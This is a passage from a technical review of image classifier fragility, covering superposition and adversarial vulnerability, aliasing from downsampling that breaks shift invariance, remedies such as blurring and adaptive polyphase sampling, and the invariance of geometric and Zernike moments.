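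The first of these experiments has a confound, since making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the packing. Gorton and Lewis reply that rarer features should make a network harder to attack, because fewer ReLUs let the perturbation through, so the confound would hide the effect. The adversarial training experiment avoids this confound by comparing networks trained on the same kind of data. These networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number.

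### Predicting attacks and transfer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) derived the best attack from the arrangement of features. In their toy task, each input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore calculate whether a perturbation has changed the right answer, which is impossible with photographs.

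The network squeezes the evidence into a few dimensions with a matrix W_e, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum. If the correct class s has weights w_s and a wrong class t has weights w_t, a perturbation δ changes the gap between their scores by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. The most damaging L2 perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attack also changes the evidence for other classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with w_t − w_s. The perturbations PGD found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weak evidence about superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the score gap and would hold for any linear network, with or without superposition.

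Varying the packing is a better test. Stevinson and colleagues changed the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

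A separate test counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the directions settled at right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When one class was forced to stay at right angles to the others in a packed network, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

The arrangement of features could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations. Networks tend to arrange features to limit interference between those that often occur together, so patterns in the data can push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement.

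Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the arrangement of features varied from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When one circular pattern governed which classes occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of perturbations between networks to the networks learning the same fragile patterns. On the superposition view, transfer also requires the networks to store those patterns in similar arrangements. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network but hardly affected others trained on the same photographs, so they might depend on how patterns overlap in that particular network.

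### Overlap between classes in image networks

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of several image classifiers. These included a vision transformer and a convolutional ResNet-50. For each successful attack, they estimated how far it pushed the score of every class. They then correlated these pushes with the overlaps between each class's direction and w_t − w_s, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the results were:

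| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, transformer | Average overlap of class directions, transformer | Clean accuracy, transformer | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

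The correlations partly follow from the network's design. Every class score is a weighted sum of the narrow layer's outputs, so an attack can change the scores only through that layer. To succeed, it has to move the layer's output at least partly along w_t − w_s, and two dimensions leave little room to move in any other direction. The correlations therefore describe how an attack also affects other classes, but they do not establish that the overlap makes the attack possible.

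The accuracy under attack counts against the superposition view. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Among images that the transformer classified correctly when clean, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues argue from the same figures that a narrow layer does not simply make the network worse at everything. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as blur, rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low. Their point about capacity is fair, but the figures also suggest that overlap between class directions is not the main reason these networks fail under attack.

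The ResNet-18 described at the start of the report supports the same conclusion. It computes ten class scores from 512 features, which is more than enough dimensions for the class directions to be at right angles, yet it classified no images correctly under attack at 8/255. But training may not use all the available dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, a 384-dimensional transformer layer went from using about 29 dimensions to about 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

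They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, as the toy networks show, but not necessary. FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s almost every time, even though the classifier had only one readout and so had no features packed together.

### Overlap in the hidden layers

Widening the last layer does not change any packing in earlier layers, where the features have no labels. Researchers estimate those features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's output from a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any one image. Each number has its own direction in the layer, which serves as an estimate of a feature's direction.

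Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, some adversarially trained and some not. With the same number of nonzero entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and they could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a layer's output simpler. If the output varied in only five directions, eight nonzero entries could rebuild it perfectly, whether or not the network's feature directions overlapped.

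Gorton and Lewis also counted the nonzero entries for attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average count from 126 to 351, as interference would, but FGSM raised it only to 128. They compared attacked images only with clean ones, so part of the rise under PGD could be a response to unusual images in general.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a conflicting result with another measure. They calculated each entry's share pᵢ of the autoencoder's total activity and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

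F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one entry has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2.

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered F by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep layers. Across the experiments, adversarial training tended to raise F in wide networks with easy tasks and lower it in narrow networks with hard tasks.

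This contradicts the prediction that robust networks always store fewer features. F measures how evenly activity is spread over the entries and ignores the angles between their directions, so the result doesn't show that interference increased. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review both results in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that we don't yet know how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

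### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features from a network, leaving fewer features to pack and so less interference.

Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if the vector representing it was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four levels of rarity tested, with features absent 78% to 90% of the time. Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears consistently there.

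In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of rarity. The ordinary network dropped none when features were absent 88% or 90% of the time.

The match is perfect, but the difference in amplitude alone may explain it. The network's task is to reconstruct its input with the smallest squared error, and the error from dropping a feature grows with the square of its amplitude. Dropping a strong feature therefore adds (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much error as dropping a weak one. Dropping all 70 weak features adds only about 8% as much error as dropping a single strong one.

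The attack is also very large compared with the weak features. According to the published code, with features absent 90% of the time, a weak feature has a value of about 0.19 when present and a strong one about 5.7. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.94, so an attacker can change a weak feature by five times its usual value but a strong one by only a sixth. Storing the weak features benefits the network little and adds 70 ways for the attacker to cause errors.

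The ordinary network kept these features despite their low amplitude, so the perturbations in training mattered, but they may not have needed to be adversarial. Random noise with the same total length would change each feature by about 0.09, half the value of a weak feature when present. A network trained on such noise might drop the same 70 features, in which case the result would be about weak signals in general.

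The weak features are also a poor stand-in for the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, which help to predict a label. Elimadi's data have no labels, and the weak features contribute almost nothing to the task. Elimadi acknowledges that the two kinds of feature only approximate the original definitions and that networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the features' amplitudes. A fairer test would make the weak features important to the task, for example by counting their squared errors 900 times as heavily. If adversarial training still removed them, their fragility would be a more convincing explanation for the removal.

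### A deciding measurement in a trained image network

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a trained image network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. To settle whether superposition reduces robustness, researchers would need to remove only the interference from such a network and measure how much its robust accuracy rises.

Suppose that the features in a layer have directions vᵢ of length 1 and activities aᵢ. When an attack changes the activities by Δaᵢ, the readout of feature j changes by

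Δaⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} Δaᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is a change in the feature itself, and the sum is interference. An experimenter could subtract the sum from every readout, run the later layers on the corrected values, and run new attacks on the altered network. At least one attack should work without gradients, in case the correction masks the gradients. The experimenter would also need to check that clean accuracy stays the same and that subtracting a random change of equal size helps less.

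If correcting for interference restored most of the lost accuracy, interference would be the main cause of the sensitivity. If it restored little, the perturbations would mostly be changing the features themselves, as they would if the network relied on fragile patterns in the images. The correction would have to start at the first layer, because interference there causes changes in later layers' features that look like ordinary ones.

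The directions vᵢ are hard to find. Sparse autoencoders preserve most of what misleads a network. Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's output in an image transformer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, using attacked images that the transformer had all misclassified. Accuracy rose to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested, and to 11% at the last. But Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. An accurate reconstruction therefore does not establish that the network uses the autoencoder's directions.

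Bereska and colleagues suggest avoiding this step by training networks with an architecture that discourages superposition and then measuring their robustness. The comparison would need networks with equal clean accuracy, and evidence that the architecture had reduced the overlap without changing which patterns the networks learned.

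## The view that downsampling breaks invariance to one-pixel shifts

CNNs can change their predictions when the whole image shifts by a single pixel, even if no attacker chose the shift. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, attribute much of this sensitivity to downsampling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only some of its values.

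### Convolution, pooling and shifts

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so if the image moves one pixel to the right, the feature map also moves one pixel to the right, with its values unchanged. Researchers call this equivariance. A ReLU preserves it because it acts on each value separately. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. The average does not depend on where the values lie, so a network built only from these steps would be invariant to shifts, apart from effects at the edges of the image.

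Downsampling destroys this property. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max pooling, which here keeps the larger value of each pair. It turns

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1  into  0, 1, 0, 1

Moving the signal one place to the left, with the first value wrapping round to the end, changes the result completely:

0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0  becomes  1, 1, 1, 1

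The average has doubled from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling cannot repair the damage.

Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first step, which is equivariant, takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the original signal. The second keeps every other value. Starting from the first value gives 0, 1, 0, 1, and starting from the second gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The network always starts from the first, so shifting the signal by one place changes the output from one set to the other. A convolution with stride 2 has the same problem.

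A shift of two places doesn't break invariance, because downsampling still keeps the same values. Each further downsampling step multiplies the shift needed for an exact match. In InceptionResNetV2, a deep CNN, the steps together shrink the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

### Aliasing

Under the sampling theorem, downsampling without loss requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Keeping every second column of the first section's image, which has black and white stripes one pixel wide, falls short of that rate. The result is entirely black or, after a one-pixel shift, entirely white. This false uniform brightness in place of the fine pattern is an example of aliasing. The same effect makes wheels appear to spin backwards in films.

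Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, derive the effect on the average. In simple terms, let S be the sum of all the values and A the alternating sum, meaning the first value minus the second plus the third and so on. Then

sum of 1st, 3rd, 5th … values = (S + A)/2

sum of 2nd, 4th, 6th … values = (S − A)/2

For Zhang's intermediate signal, S is 6 and A is −2, so the two sets of samples sum to 2 and 4. A measures the strength of the finest possible pattern, and if A is zero, both sets have the same average. Azulay and Weiss prove the general result that global pooling is invariant to shifts if the feature map satisfies the sampling theorem.

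### One-pixel changes to ImageNet photographs

Azulay and Weiss measured the problem on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using four ways to make a pair of nearly identical images:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels along its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
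- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the nearby photograph.
- They kept the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel.

They recorded how often the network's top answer changed, and by how much the probability of the original top answer changed on average. The second measure guards against counting mere coin-flips between two nearly tied classes. They tested six pretrained networks from two software packages, Keras and PyTorch. Five of them gave these results for one-pixel shifts:

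| Network | Answer changed, cropped | Answer changed, on black | Mean change in probability, cropped | Mean change in probability, on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |

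Each photograph received a single change fixed in advance, with no search for a shift that would fool the network. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same basic design, but their answers change at very different rates, so the downsampling steps alone do not determine the rate.

Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on features from different depths of the network. A one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and more often for those trained on deeper layers, as expected if repeated downsampling breaks invariance.

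### Why training on shifted images is not enough

These networks were all trained on random crops, so their training data included many photographs shifted by slightly different amounts. Azulay and Weiss argue that this technique, called data augmentation, teaches invariance only for images that resemble the training set, and that photographers' habits limit the variety in that set. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show the dog's face close up and in the centre. A network can classify these correctly after any small shift without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

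Two tests support this. When the photograph on the black background was about 220 pixels across, close to the usual input size, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate for the more modern networks was about 30%. Azulay and Weiss also scored ordinary crops by their similarity to the ten nearest training images, using ResNet50's features. Both measures of sensitivity were close to zero for the most typical images, while the answer changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

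A CNN with downsampling can therefore be sensitive to one-pixel shifts, although training makes this hard to detect on images similar to the training data. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, extra augmentation helped mainly with the kinds of image used in training. A CNN without downsampling was exactly invariant, even for image sizes not used in training, and about as accurate as one with downsampling. However, removing downsampling requires a very large amount of computation for large photographs.

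### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang's method, BlurPool, puts the blur between the two steps of max pooling. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the intermediate signal 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and then repeats. The two possible sets of samples are now

0.5, 1, 0.5, 1  and  0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75

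They still differ, but their averages are equal. The filter removes the alternating pattern exactly, since −1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 0. For a convolution with stride 2, Zhang computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the result, and only then discards values.

Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives two randomly shifted crops of the same photograph the same label. On ImageNet, the widest of three blur filters had these effects:

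| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MobileNetv2 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

Blurring discards detail, so the small gains in accuracy were surprising. Doubling ResNet50's layers raised its consistency to only 89.8%, a smaller gain than blurring produced. Blurring also lowered ResNet50's average error on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C from 60.6% to 58.1%.

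On CIFAR-10, the strongest blur raised the consistency of a VGG network trained with augmentation from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered its accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, consistency with one filter fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, which suggests that ordinary training does not favor shift invariance for its own sake. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines the method by predicting a different blur for each location.

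Blurring cannot guarantee invariance, because the nonlinearities that follow can undo its effect. An example adapted from Azulay and Weiss starts with a single 1 among zeros and blurs it with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or, after a one-place shift, 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sets add up to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. No amount of blurring rules this out, because the samples always differ slightly and a threshold can fall between them.

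When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on the small photographs placed on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the networks' prediction about 15% of the time. For unusual crops, the rate was up to 20%.

### Choosing the sampling grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić change which samples the network keeps, without blurring them. With stride 2, an image has four possible sampling grids, since the network can start from an odd or even row and an odd or even column. A one-pixel shift only changes which grid holds which values. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the sum of squares on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum.

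In Zhang's example, the sum of squares is 2 for [0, 1, 0, 1] and 4 for [1, 1, 1, 1], so the method keeps [1, 1, 1, 1] both before and after the shift. Later ReLUs do not break the invariance, because the samples the method keeps are exactly the same apart from a possible shift.

Chaman and Dokmanić first tested circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet without shifted images was consistent 80.4% of the time. The strongest blur raised this to 87.9%. Adaptive sampling raised it to 100% and increased clean accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Networks with adaptive sampling were fully consistent even before training. They also stayed consistent on CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, where a network with blurring was consistent 89.2% of the time and one trained on shifted images 84.9%.

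The perfect score, however, depends on the artificial treatment of the edges. Circular shifts are unrealistic, because when a camera moves, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. These differences at the edge can spread through the layers and change the sums of squares that select the grid. With ordinary padding and shifted crops on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was consistent 90.8% of the time without any remedy, 95.1% with either adaptive sampling or the strongest blur, and 96.3% with both.

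*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) trains the network to choose the grid, instead of always taking the one with the largest sum of squares.

### Realistic shifts and large models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully visible. The networks included open-CLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on very large image collections, and an alias-free CNN that is exactly invariant to circular shifts. They checked whether a shift changed the predicted label, and tested the features directly by checking whether it changed which of 1,300 photographs from the same class was most similar. The table gives the share of photographs for which no one-pixel shift changed the result.

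| Network | Label never changed | Most similar photograph never changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| open-CLIP | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free CNN | 97.3% | 89.8% |

The features are clearly less stable than the labels. But the search is a demanding test, because a tiny change in the features can reverse the order of two photographs that are almost equally similar to the query.

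Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every 140 × 140 crop of a 224 × 224 photograph, and the network sees only the highest-scoring crop. After a one-pixel shift, most of the same crops are still available, so the same one usually wins. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it stays the same under all one-pixel shifts is at least

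((85 − 2)/(85 + 2))² ≈ 91%

where 85 is the number of crop positions along each side. With DINOv2, the share of photographs whose nearest match never changed rose from 62.4% to 95.1%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

### Newer tests on transformers and CNNs

Vision transformers also downsample, because they turn each patch of the image, often 16 pixels wide, into one list of numbers. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) compared the original XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, with a version that used adaptive sampling and an alias-free version.

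The alias-free version filters out fine detail before each downsampling step and also handles the problem with nonlinearities. It enlarges the feature map to a finer grid, applies the nonlinearity there, removes the new fine detail and returns to the original grid. XCiT's main attention layers, which combine information from different patches, are already equivariant to shifts, so Michaeli and Soudry kept them. On ImageNet, with circular shifts, the results were:

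| Version | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The worst shift is the most damaging of the 169 that move the picture by at most 6 pixels in each direction. The original network lost 11 points of accuracy under this test. Adaptive sampling is less effective for half-pixel shifts because these create new pixel values instead of moving the old ones to another grid. The alias-free version was also the most accurate under realistic camera shifts, compared with the other two versions and three other transformers, but it took seven times as long to train as the original.

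*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) runs a transformer with the patch grid in several positions and averages the results. This avoids retraining but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

Shift sensitivity also has causes other than downsampling. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) studied VGG-16, whose last layers give each position in the feature map its own weights. Replacing these layers with global average pooling cut the average relative loss of accuracy under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss followed the pooling grid, and accuracy recovered when the shift was a multiple of the stride. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) takes another approach and builds these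 moments into the network.

### Why shift invariance does not stop chosen perturbations

Aliasing explains how a network can produce different outputs for two nearly identical views of an object. It is a poor explanation of adversarial perturbations, because discarding values cannot increase the L2 distance between two signals. In Zhang's example, the distance between the original and shifted signals falls from 2 before max pooling to about 1.41 afterwards. Pooling gives different outputs for the same pattern, but it does not amplify the difference, so a small perturbation has to grow in other parts of the network, such as the convolutions.

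Blurring weakens some perturbations. If an attacker adds ε to odd columns and subtracts it from even ones, plain downsampling turns the pattern into a uniform change of ε, whereas Zhang's three-weight filter erases it. But an attacker who knows about the filter can choose a coarser pattern that passes through.

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, tested CNNs with no downsampling before the final global average. These networks were exactly invariant to circular shifts, but PGD attacks still made them misclassify images. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, they were about as accurate on clean images as fully connected networks but less robust, especially against large perturbations. They also varied only the padding of one CNN design, which raised its consistency under shifts from 18% to 98%, and found that the more invariant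 versions were less robust.

A simple case shows how invariance can make a classifier fragile. One class is a white dot (+1) on a grey background (0), and the other is a black dot (−1). A linear classifier that knows where the dot will be can put all its weight on that pixel. An attacker then needs an L2 perturbation of 1, which turns the dot grey.

A shift-invariant classifier must recognise the dot at any of d positions. If its weight vector has length 1, its score for a white dot at position i is the weight wᵢ, so every weight must be positive. Setting all the weights to 1/√d makes the smallest one as large as possible, but even then an attacker needs a perturbation of only 1/√d. In a 28 × 28 picture, this is about 0.036, or about 0.0013 per pixel. With equal weights, the classifier relies only on average brightness, which the dot barely affects. Singla and colleagues prove that very wide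 convolutional networks with global average pooling behave the same way on this task, and they found the same 1/√d pattern in an ordinary trained CNN.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. AlexNet is less consistent under shifts than newer CNNs but was more robust to adversarial attacks on ImageNet. Vision transformers were also less consistent and more robust than ResNets. These networks differ in many other ways, so shift invariance may not explain the differences in robustness.

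Shift invariance can also make a network more robust, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues built two artificial tasks with 50 training signals in each class and measured the average L2 perturbation needed to fool a fully connected network and a shift-invariant CNN. With random signals, the average was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the CNN. With regular waves, whose frequencies differed between the classes, it was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the CNN. Shifting a wave produces another wave of the same frequency, but the shifted copies of a random signal spread in all directions and can come close to those of the other class. They tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when it narrows the gap between the classes.

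## The case for designed descriptors such as geometric moments

A designed descriptor is a list of features that a person defines by formula, so anyone can work out on paper how it responds to a shift, a rotation or noise. Geometric moments are a classic example. In 1962, Ming-Kuei Hu combined them into seven numbers that stay the same when an object moves, turns or changes size. The features of a CNN with downsampling do not stay exactly the same even when an object only moves.

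### Removing position and size

A geometric moment is a sum of pixel brightnesses, each weighted by powers of the pixel's coordinates. If f(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the raw moment is

m_pq = Σ xᵖ y^q f(x, y)

and its order is p + q. The moment of order 0, m₀₀, is the total brightness. Dividing m₁₀ and m₀₁ by m₀₀ gives the centroid (x̄, ȳ), the image's centre of mass.

Raw moments change when the object moves. Suppose three pixels in one row, at columns 4, 5 and 6, have brightness 1 and the rest of the image is black. Then m₂₀ = 16 + 25 + 36 = 77. Moving them three columns to the right changes m₂₀ to 49 + 64 + 81 = 194.

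Central moments measure coordinates from the centroid instead:

μ_pq = Σ (x − x̄)ᵖ (y − ȳ)^q f(x, y)

The bar's centroid is at column 5 before the move and column 8 after it. The pixels' column offsets from the centroid are −1, 0 and 1 both times, so μ₂₀ stays at 2. In general, a shift of a columns adds a to every bright pixel's column number x. It also adds a · m₀₀ to m₁₀, which moves the centroid x̄ by a, so x − x̄ stays the same for every pixel.

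Size needs one more step. Enlarging an object by a factor s multiplies every distance from the centroid by s, and the object covers s² times the area. The moment μ_pq therefore grows by a factor of s^(p+q+2), while μ₀₀ grows by s². The normalised moment divides by the power of total brightness that grows equally fast:

ν_pq = μ_pq / μ₀₀^(1 + (p+q)/2)

For a white square with sides of length L, μ₀₀ is L² and μ₂₀ is L⁴/12, so ν₂₀ is 1/12 whatever the size.

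This division does not correct for lighting. If every pixel becomes twice as bright, μ₂₀ doubles but μ₀₀² quadruples, so ν₂₀ halves.

### Hu's invariants

The first two of Hu's seven invariants use moments of order 2:

ψ₁ = ν₂₀ + ν₀₂

ψ₂ = (ν₂₀ − ν₀₂)² + 4ν₁₁²

ψ₁ weights each pixel by its squared distance from the centroid, which a rotation does not change. For ψ₂, it helps to write each pixel's position relative to the centroid as a complex number z = x + iy. The sum of z² f(x, y) is then μ₂₀ − μ₀₂ + 2iμ₁₁, and the square of its magnitude is ψ₂ before normalisation. A rotation by an angle α multiplies every z by e^(iα), and so multiplies the sum by e^(2iα). That factor has magnitude 1, so ψ₂ does not change.

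ψ₁ measures how spread out the object is, and ψ₂ how elongated. The three-pixel bar has ψ₁ ≈ 0.222 and ψ₂ ≈ 0.049. Standing it on end swaps ν₂₀ and ν₀₂ and leaves both invariants the same. A disc and a square have ψ₂ = 0, because they spread equally in every direction. The ratio ψ₂/ψ₁² is also free of the lighting problem, since doubling the brightness divides both parts by four.

The other five invariants involve moments of order 3, which measure asymmetry, and are partly redundant. Hao, Mo and Li (2021), in *Geometric Moment Invariants to Motion Blur*, cite a later finding that ψ₇² = ψ₃ψ₄³ − ψ₅², and conclude that ψ₇ can be dropped without loss. But the formula does not determine the sign of ψ₇, which is useful because it reverses when the image is mirrored.

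Hu's invariants can change when an object is slanted or when a flat object is seen at an angle. *Image Analysis by Moments* (Pawlak, 2006) lists other invariants that stay the same in these cases. The simplest is (μ₂₀μ₀₂ − μ₁₁²)/μ₀₀⁴.

### Why rotation does not change the magnitude of a Zernike moment

Zernike moments handle rotation more directly. They use polar coordinates inside a disc of radius 1 centred on the object, where ρ is a point's distance from the centre and θ its angle:

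A_pq = ∫∫ f(ρ, θ) R_pq(ρ) e^(−iqθ) ρ dρ dθ

R_pq is a fixed polynomial in the distance ρ, such as R₂₀ = 2ρ² − 1. The weighting pattern repeats q times around the circle, where q is a whole number.

Pawlak's proof of invariance takes one substitution. Rotating the image by α gives a new image whose brightness at angle θ is the old brightness at θ − α. Writing φ for θ − α, the new moment is

A′_pq = ∫∫ f(ρ, θ − α) R_pq(ρ) e^(−iqθ) ρ dρ dθ

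= ∫∫ f(ρ, φ) R_pq(ρ) e^(−iq(φ+α)) ρ dρ dφ

= e^(−iqα) A_pq

The angle φ still covers the full circle, so the integral is otherwise the same. The factor e^(−iqα) has magnitude 1, so |A′_pq| = |A_pq|. For example, a rotation of 30° multiplies a moment with q = 3 by −i, so 3 + 4i becomes 4 − 3i, and both have magnitude 5.

The proof does not use the polynomial R_pq. *A Survey of Orthogonal Moments for Image Representation* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the angular factor must have this form but can be multiplied by any function of distance. There is therefore a large family of rotation-invariant moments that differ only in how they weight the distance from the centre.

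Keeping only a moment's magnitude discards the information in its phase. Pawlak notes that an image and its mirror image have the same magnitudes, so magnitudes cannot distinguish a "b" from a "d". Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis (1984), in *Recognitive Aspects of Moment Invariants*, describe how to recover most of the phase information by multiplying moments so that their rotation factors cancel. For instance, rotating the image turns the square of a moment with q = 1 by the same angle as a moment with q = 2, so the angle between them stays the same.

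### The argument for formulas over training

Qi and colleagues name three weaknesses of learned features. The features need a large and varied training set, whereas moments need no training images. They also take a lot of time and memory to compute, and they cope with geometric changes only if training includes transformed copies of the images, which adds to the computation.

When a designed descriptor is proven invariant, the invariance holds for every image that meets the conditions of the proof, however unusual. Training a network on shifted copies of images does not guarantee this. Azulay and Weiss found that this training protected less well against shifts in photographs unlike those in the training set.

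Supporters also point out that each number has a known meaning. Irvine, Dundar and colleagues (2014), in *IM*, a guide to software for computing moments, compare them to the mean, variance and skewness of a statistical distribution. The low orders describe an object's general shape:

| Moments | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m₀₀ | Total brightness, or area if every pixel is 0 or 1 |
| m₁₀/m₀₀ and m₀₁/m₀₀ | Position of the centroid |
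| μ₂₀ and μ₀₂ | Horizontal and vertical spread |
| μ₁₁, with μ₂₀ and μ₀₂ | Direction of the longest axis |
| μ₃₀ and μ₀₃ | Horizontal and vertical asymmetry |

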